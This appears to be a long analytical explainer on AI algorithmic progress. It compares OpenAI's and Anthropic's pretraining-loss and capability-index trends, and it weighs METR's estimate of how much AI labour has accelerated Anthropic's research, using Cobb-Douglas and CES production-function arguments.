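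One critic replied that Byrnes had underestimated algorithms, because recent Chinese models use many techniques that Gundlach's team never tested. The critic credited one of these, the Muon optimiser, with about a twofold gain on its own. Byrnes had first estimated that the core algorithm had improved only 3- to 5-fold since the transformer and Chinchilla, and he raised his estimate to 10-fold after comments like these.

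The same critic gave an example of a large gain without distillation or synthetic data. DeepMind's 2021 Gopher models needed about a tenth as much compute as two open model families from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Either better data or undisclosed techniques could explain the result, and outsiders can't tell which without retraining the models on the same data.

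Another commenter questioned Byrnes's claim that distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running models. The commenter argued that distillation should give small models a single large boost, and then small and large models should improve at the same rate. Byrnes replied with an example in which one developer distils an older model into a new one with 100 billion parameters, and another gets the same scores by distilling a newer, better model into one with only 40 billion. Costs can therefore keep falling even if distillation doesn't improve, as long as the large models keep getting better. The commenter accepted this for models of a fixed size.

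### Whether automated researchers could speed up data progress

If most data gains come from testing, AI systems that do research could speed them up considerably. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that much past work on pretraining data looks easy to automate, since a system could propose a filter, train a model on the filtered data and check its score. Such tests can take little compute. The largest known training run used as much compute as 50 million runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP each.

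Tests on small models can also mislead, because the best filter for a small model may be too strict for a large one. Automated researchers would still need some large experiments to learn which results hold at scale. They would also have a limited supply of text, and no filter can improve a fixed collection indefinitely.

AI systems could design tasks and write grading software faster than people do, and Ho suggests that better environments might even be enough for a software intelligence explosion. Paid expert labour is harder to speed up. A project that needs demonstrations from doctors or bankers has to wait for those experts to produce them, unless AI systems can already do the work well enough to replace the experts.

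Forethought argues that progress will become harder once the data is as good as the best human work. Until then, developers can draw on the quality already present in experts' knowledge or complex software. Beyond that level, AI systems have to create better examples themselves, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and then training on the answer. Newly invented research methods would cause a further delay, because models would have little to learn about them from. Today's models learned about transformers from millions of human-written articles and programs, and no such collection would exist for a design an AI system had just invented.

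Forethought nevertheless expects these problems to slow a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, and would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. This assumes that creating better data stays about equally hard at each later stage. If it became steadily harder, the delays would grow and progress might not accelerate. Patel and Han's results can't show whether it will become harder, because their datasets mostly measure how well people have learned to select from existing text.

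## Pretraining loss and capability scores as yardsticks

Patel and Han could test only models far smaller than those of leading companies. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on limits based on it. Kaplan replied twelve days later with figures for Anthropic's models and argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The two companies' figures are also useful for measuring progress, because loss and capability scores began improving faster at different times.

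### How the two yardsticks work

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates how to calculate pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model is given the first three words and assigns "chocolate" a probability of 40%, the loss for that token is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The model's loss is the average over all tokens in a test text, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity.

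Pretraining loss doesn't reflect a model's ability to reason at length before answering, because the model has to predict each token immediately. It also leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining.

Loss can even get worse without making the finished model less useful. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training and training the model to do something other than predict the next token. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme case. A model that never outputs the letter Z assigns it zero probability, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

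The best-known capability index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It is based on item response theory, a technique for comparing people who have taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a standard version for a similar index of mathematical ability:

probability of a correct answer = σ(a·(θ − b))

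Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If a is 0.1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model 10 points better has a 73% chance. Analysts can place two models on the same scale even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link the tests. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, which combines public and internal benchmarks.

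The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI scaled its mathematics index to match the ECI by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Ten points is therefore half the gap between those two models' scores and doesn't correspond to any fixed reduction in compute.

### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The table combines some of the results, as 机器之心 and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) report them, with the AECI scores Kaplan published for the same models.

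| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written with Tom Cunningham for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the released models' loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR now estimates that the decline became four to ten times as fast, depending on how one fits the trend.

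The earlier rate of 0.022 averages two different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, then hardly changed for more than two years, apart from GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. The sevenfold acceleration therefore partly reflects loss starting to fall again after a long stall.

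Some of the standstill might come from how loss was measured. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be equivalent to 0.859 with the old tokenizer, a clear improvement on GPT-4. The tokenizer change could explain a flat stretch after GPT-4, but not the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

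The philosopher Toby Ord worries instead that newer models do better on this test because developers now train them on more code. OpenAI also admits that the test set is small. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight models' loss on code was strongly correlated with their loss on web text and other material. That makes Ord's explanation less likely, although OpenAI may have shifted towards code more than the developers of those models did.

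Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show how much effective compute grew. By the power law in the section on scale-dependent innovations, a fall in loss from L₁ to L₂ is worth a factor of

((L₁ − F) / (L₂ − F))^(1/α)

in effective compute. Suppose α is 0.1 and loss falls from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. If the floor F is zero, the factor is about 4. If F is 0.5, it is about 39. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for this code, and Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor as a difficulty with using loss for limits.

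### Explanations for the 2026 break

Larger training runs could have caused the break without any new methods. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka says he would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP instead. If the new models fell on the same curve of loss against compute as the old ones, better methods would have contributed little.

Another explanation is that OpenAI applied several years of research at once. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and trained a few progressively larger models on chips it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would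 have been long enough, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months.

This explanation fits the size of the fall in loss fairly well. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by 0.143, or 0.057 a year, which is 2.6 times METR's earlier rate but slower than the fall between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If research had continued steadily while OpenAI's pretraining stalled, the average over the whole period would be a better guide to the pace of research than the 2026 rate.

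The most important possibility is that AI systems have sped up the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's investigation of Anthropic that AI had probably already doubled the pace of progress there. But AI can't have caused a particular gain at OpenAI if researchers found the method behind it before AI systems were much help to them.

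OpenAI could test the explanations by publishing the date it discovered each important method used in its 2026 models. It could also train a small model with the 2024 recipe and again with each later recipe, using the same compute each time, to see how much the methods contributed.

The next few models will give outsiders some evidence about why loss fell. If the fall came from a backlog of research and unused chips, it should slow once OpenAI has used both up. If AI researchers caused it, it should continue as long as they keep improving and good ideas don't become too hard to find. The unreleased model's loss of 0.732 shows no slowdown so far, but it is only one model. The explanations also overlap, since gw's account includes both larger runs and better methods.

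### Anthropic's models

Anthropic's curve is another check, because AI assistance should have affected both companies. The table shows the figures 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts.

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
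| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
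| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI used different test data, so a Claude model at 0.237 doesn't necessarily predict text better than an OpenAI model at 0.761.

Much of the steepening that 机器之心 describes in Anthropic's curve in 2026 depends on unreleased models. Between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, loss fell by about 0.020 a year. 机器之心 dates Fable 5.2 to September, which gives a fall of about 0.031 a year after Mythos Preview. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, is from November, which gives only about 0.022. The decline in loss for released models therefore sped up by at most about half. Loss fell by 0.052 a year across the three unreleased models, but they cover only three months. Adding them to a series of released models also exaggerates the acceleration, because Anthropic presumably had better unreleased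 models in earlier years too.

*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR similarly sees a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's stayed fairly flat. This slightly favours gw's explanation, since a company that never stalled would have no backlog to apply. It isn't strong evidence against AI assistance, which Anthropic might have used mainly to improve reinforcement learning.

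Loss can miss differences in capability, most clearly among the three Sonnet models. They have the same loss to three decimal places, but the last scores 10.5 points higher on the AECI than the first. The gap is even larger between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in score. Ranking models by loss would put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher.

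Kaplan attributes these gains to large-scale reinforcement learning. This is convincing for o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length. But a higher score at the same loss only shows that the improvement came from outside pretraining. Some of the 22 points may come from extra compute for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning rather than from a new idea.

### How much loss misses

Ivanov tried to measure how fast models improve at a given loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and calculated the loss of the pretrained model behind each. He then fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date:

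ECI = constant + c·loss + d·(release date)

The coefficient d, the yearly gain at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. So models at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (interval 35% to 75%). Measuring loss on web text instead of code hardly changed the result.

Reinforcement learning may not have caused 52% of progress, because the 6.9 points include everything that raises scores without lowering loss, such as tuning models to benchmarks or letting them reason for longer. The regression also has the weakness that Whitfill found in Ho and colleagues' equation. If developers with better pretrained models are also better at reinforcement learning, the regression will attribute some of the gains from reinforcement learning to lower loss, and 6.9 will be too low. The estimate also leaves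 out the jump in scores when reasoning was introduced, because every model in the sample is a reasoning model.

### Why the capability index sped up earlier

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) accelerated in 2024, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat. Epoch AI first estimated that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that models complete half the time, began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

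An acceleration in April can't have come from released reasoning models, because the first appeared in September. But the estimated date is imprecise because there are few record-setting models. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later data. For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well.

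The fourth measure, based on the machine learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused reinforcement learning on these conditions. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where software can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The acceleration may therefore have been smaller in other kinds of work.

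The industry-wide trend also hides differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, points out that the acceleration in 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's. Progress at Anthropic sped up only in late 2025, again by a factor of about two. Many people attribute the later change to AI coding agents, but nobody explained OpenAI's similar change that way, because agents weren't good enough at the time. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic got it later. If so, part of what looks like a new acceleration in AI research is the spread of a known method.

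The early 2026 break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in the ECI or in METR's own capability index (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Techkoll reports that three METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a note that had less review than METR's usual reports. They suggest that a model's score depends both on how well it predicts each token and on how well it uses many tokens to solve a problem. Loss measures only the prediction of each token, while the two indices also reflect how well a model uses many tokens, because they let it write as many as are useful.

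Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that before 2026 better prediction added 2 points a year to the capability index and better use of tokens added 12. If those contributions then changed to 10 and 4, loss would start falling much faster, but the index would still rise 14 points a year.

This is plausible, but it requires one kind of progress to slow around when the other sped up. A company that moved staff and chips from reinforcement learning to pretraining might produce that pattern, though there is no direct evidence that OpenAI did. Some indirect support comes from OpenAI's finding that models with lower loss can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which 机器之心 describes. A capability index that gave every model the same small number of tokens would be a better test. If METR's researchers are right, OpenAI's scores on it should have accelerated in 2026 rather than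 2024.

A simpler explanation is that the index's units are arbitrary. Equal falls in loss need not produce equal gains in points, so a sharp bend in one curve could look slight in the other.

### Less than 10²⁶ FLOP

Kaplan's claim that algorithmic progress has dominated came with the disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic didn't simply move compute from one stage of training to another. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

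The disclosure is good evidence that Anthropic's methods are efficient. xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so any Claude model under the limit that outperforms it needed less than a fifth of the compute. Some of that difference may reflect differences between companies rather than progress over time. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Mertens and colleagues also found large and lasting differences between developers.

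An upper limit for one year isn't enough to show that algorithms dominated. Under growth accounting, algorithms contribute more than half of progress only if efficiency grows faster than training compute, and Anthropic hasn't said how fast its training compute grew. Suppose a 2026 model used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and efficiency tripled every year. If a comparable model from 2024 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, algorithms contributed 59% of the growth in effective compute. If the earlier model used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, they contributed 39%. Kaplan can see the real figures and may well be right, but readers can't check the claim from what Anthropic has published.

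The disclosure also doesn't show where the efficiency came from. Better data contributed more than better model recipes in Patel and Han's small experiments, and it could have done the same at Anthropic. Producing some of that data may have taken a lot of compute that the total for the training run leaves out. If a larger model with a trillion active parameters generated 10 trillion tokens of training text, that alone would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training the larger model would take far more.

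Kaplan expects that a developer that puts no limits on its internal research could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. Its total compute might still be much larger. If it ran a hundred experiments of 10²⁵ FLOP each to find a better method, they would use 10²⁷ FLOP, at least ten times as much as the model it released. A rival that thought of the same method without experiments could report the same training compute.

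## What produces the ideas: researchers, AI labour and experiment compute

Researchers can find a better method by running a hundred experiments, or by thinking harder and running five. Economists model this trade-off by treating progress in methods as the output of two inputs, research labour and experiment compute. Labour now includes work by AI systems. How much those systems can speed up research depends on whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

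### How labour and compute combine

A production function is an equation that gives the output obtained from each combination of inputs. The most common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

R = L^a · K^(1−a)

R is research output, L is labour and K is experiment compute, all measured relative to their starting levels. The weight a is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.55, then 1% more labour raises output by about 0.55%, however much labour the laboratory already has. Enough labour can therefore make up for any shortage of compute, though with compute fixed, each doubling of output takes about 3.5 times as much labour.

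The constant-elasticity (CES) function is more general:

R = [a·L^ρ + (1−a)·K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will increase compute per researcher by about σ%. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ equals 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas.

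The table shows how many times research output rises when labour increases and compute stays fixed, with a at 0.55.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.5 | 12.6 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.8 | 35.4 | no limit |

At σ = 0.5 the function simplifies to 1/(0.55/L + 0.45). As L grows, 0.55/L approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.45, or about 2.2. Without more experiment compute, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would therefore only slightly more than double the pace of research.

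Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines serial labour acceleration. It is fourfold if a company would be just as happy to swap its AI help for employees who did four hours of work in every hour. This measure is more useful than a count of staff, because extra people partly duplicate each other's work. For the same reason, "ten times the labour" here doesn't mean ten times the staff.

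### Estimates from company budgets

Parker Whitfill, who raised the selection-bias objection to efficiency estimates, worked with Cheryl Wu to estimate σ from how AI companies divide their budgets. If a company minimises costs under a CES function, then

K/L = constant × (w/r)^σ

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu could therefore estimate σ by comparing changes in compute per employee with changes in relative prices. They used data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, and adjusted for lasting differences between the companies.

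Much of the data involved guesswork. Headcounts came from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wages came from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a reported ratio of research to training spending at OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every company and year.

With experiment compute (K) measured in operations, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.68 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. At that value, ten times the labour would raise output about fivefold.

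Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. As those models grow, the same compute is enough for fewer such experiments. Measuring K as the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.30. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is compatible with zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

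An invented example shows how the same budgets can give opposite answers. Suppose wages stay constant, compute gets ten times cheaper, and a company increases its research compute per employee 100-fold. Compute use per employee has risen by a larger factor than the price has fallen, so σ appears to be 2. But suppose the largest training runs also grew 1,000-fold over the same period. An experiment of that size then costs 100 times as much as before, and the company can run only a tenth as many per employee. The number of experiments per employee has fallen by a smaller factor than their price has risen, so σ appears to be 0.5.

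Whitfill and Wu prefer the version based on experiments. They argue that if the version based on operations were right, adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result. They conclude that compute could be a major bottleneck, but they don't put much weight on imperfect data from four companies. A particular problem is that they assume a fixed ratio of research to training compute, which practically means assuming that the number of frontier-size experiments never changed. The estimate of −0.10 therefore depends mostly on changes in headcount and prices.

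The analysis also treats all labour as the same. A commenter pointed out that faster or more capable researchers might make up for a lack of compute, for example by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones, even if a larger number of ordinary researchers couldn't. Companies have never been able to buy much labour of that kind, so we can learn little about its effect from their past budgets.

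### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

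METR estimated that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, it judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

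The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier figure of about 1.7 to 1.9. If the earlier period contains mostly released models, some of that increase comes from comparing released models with internal ones.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's contribution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

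Outsiders can't properly check the 80%. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on this assessment, says the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI now drives most of the acceleration. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle whether the figure is right.

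The cause of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the policy's threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where the acceleration plausibly comes from AI doing research rather than from more compute or other inputs. In the public version of an August 2026 document, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

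### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI labour doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra explains that capabilities depend on both training compute and methods. If growth in training compute hasn't sped up, better methods have to provide all the acceleration. If methods normally supply 60% of the growth in effective compute, doubling that growth would require them to improve about 2.7 times as fast (1 + 1/0.6).

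Labour is only one input to better methods. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights on labour and experiment compute, so if compute is fixed, speeding up progress by some factor requires increasing labour by the square of that factor. Her range of two to three times faster progress in methods therefore implies four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier improvements sooner, so she thinks the increase needed now may be about tenfold.

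Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which fits this estimate surprisingly well. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early-2025 METR trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic survey of its staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

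Cotra's calculation also depends heavily on Cobb-Douglas. If σ were 0.5 and experiment compute stayed on its old path, extra labour could make methods improve at most 2.2 times as fast, not 2.7. So if METR's estimate is right, either the inputs aren't strong complements or Anthropic also increased its experiment compute faster than before.

### Tadepalli's division of the credit

Tadepalli argues that Anthropic did increase it, and that METR gave AI some of the credit that belongs to compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in experiment compute. He uses a Cobb-Douglas function with weights that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed:

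software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Suppose AI doubles effective labour. Each unit of experiment compute then becomes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as valuable, because researchers have more ideas to test. If the price of extra compute stays the same, Anthropic should keep adding experiment compute until it has doubled too. Progress then doubles, with a factor of 1.46 from labour and 1.37 from compute.

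On a logarithmic scale, labour gets 55% of the credit and compute gets 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the part of the acceleration that METR credited to AI:

- AI labour: 0.80 × 0.55 = 44%
- Experiment compute: 0.80 × 0.45 = 36%
- Other causes: the remaining 20%

If the 1.9-fold acceleration divides this way, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.5 times as fast as before with the same AI help but no extra experiments.

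The calculation assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, Tadepalli himself thinks this is probably false. To get more compute, Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them away from training models and serving customers, and both could become more expensive as it needs more.

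If the marginal cost of compute K rises as K^e, the best response to an increase in labour L is to raise compute only in proportion to L^(0.55/(0.55+e)). More of the credit then goes to AI labour, as the table shows.

| Rise in marginal cost when experiment compute doubles | AI's share of the effect of labour and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 63% | 50% |
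| 50% | 72% | 57% |
| 100% | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 81% | 64% |

Tadepalli emphasises that marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling for AI's share to reach 80%. This is the case in the last row, where 81% is AI's share of the combined effect of labour and compute. But his claim that AI contributed less than half of the whole acceleration fails if marginal cost rises by more than about 15% per doubling. Chips are scarce enough that such a rise seems likely.

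He also considers whether Anthropic might have been slow to move compute into research. AI could account for 80% of the combined effect only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. He finds this hard to believe, because dividing up compute is one of the most important decisions an AI company makes.

A much larger weight on labour would also favour AI, but spending patterns suggest a smaller one. Under Cobb-Douglas, a company that minimises costs spends on each input in proportion to its weight. Tadepalli cites Epoch AI estimates that staff cost less than research compute, which would put the weight on labour below 0.55.

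METR's interviews with Anthropic staff give his argument some support. One researcher said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones worked. Testing that many ideas takes more experiments as well as more code.

The fourfold yearly growth in the company's total compute spending is less helpful for explaining an acceleration, because if spending had always grown that fast, its effect would already be part of the old trend. Experiment compute could explain an acceleration only if it grew faster after October 2025 than before.

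Tadepalli and METR may also be answering different questions. Anthropic might never have bought the extra experiments if AI hadn't made them worth running, in which case it is reasonable to credit AI with their effect. But a forecast of how fast research would go with a fixed stock of chips, as in a software intelligence explosion, should exclude that effect. Tadepalli's split is better suited to such a forecast, and it also makes limits on research compute look more useful to regulators.

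### Reinforcement learning arriving later

The acceleration might also have come mostly from a known method, large-scale reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist suggests that this method reached Anthropic later than it reached OpenAI. If so, METR's starting period, March 2024 to October 2025, is a poor baseline, because Anthropic's progress in that period would mostly reflect the time before it got the method's full benefit. The index could then have sped up afterwards even if AI labour contributed little. Epoch AI found two- to threefold faster progress among reasoning models, which would be enough to explain a 1.9-fold acceleration.

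METR's access to internal data counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that Anthropic just spent much more on reinforcement learning. Its evaluators saw figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute in each domain and should have noticed such an increase, but they still credited AI with most of the current acceleration. However, a company can also move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total, or get better results from the same amount by copying what others have learned.

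Before METR's assessment, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raised a related possibility. Anthropic had been behind the trend on Epoch AI's capability index, so a period of fast progress could have been the company catching up.

As with OpenAI's pretraining loss, later models should help separate these explanations, since AI labour should keep speeding up progress unless compute or good ideas run short. METR foresaw no significant shortage of experiment compute over the following twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

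### Measures of AI-led research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI systems speed up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies. The measurements Anthropic published in September 2026 cover AI-led research, compute allocation and how well people oversee its AI agents.

Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This is a share of work, which is hard to convert into a speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work researchers would otherwise do and gave them no other help, they would finish everything in 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Researchers also use AI in work they lead themselves, so the actual speed-up could be much higher. It could also be lower if the work Claude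 leads is less important than the rest.

Figures on compute allocation could help test Tadepalli's argument, but only if they go back far enough. The share used for experiments at one date doesn't show whether experiment compute has started to grow faster. Even with a constant share, experiment compute would grow faster if Anthropic's total compute did.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated the speed-up from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. Anthropic had reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function with code and other work as inputs, the speed-up is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

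He then tried a CES function, where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between code and a researcher's other work.

| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up in research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The result is nearly the same whether code can replace other work or is useful only alongside it, because two effects nearly cancel when code output rises about eightfold. If code is useful only alongside other work, researchers spend less time on it as it gets faster to write. AI must then have sped up coding enormously to produce eight times as much, which has freed a lot of time for other work. If code can replace other work, researchers spend more time on it, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount.

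Kwa also considered that AI might help less with the most important code, which lowers the range to 2.33–2.66. His central estimate is about 2.5, though he says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

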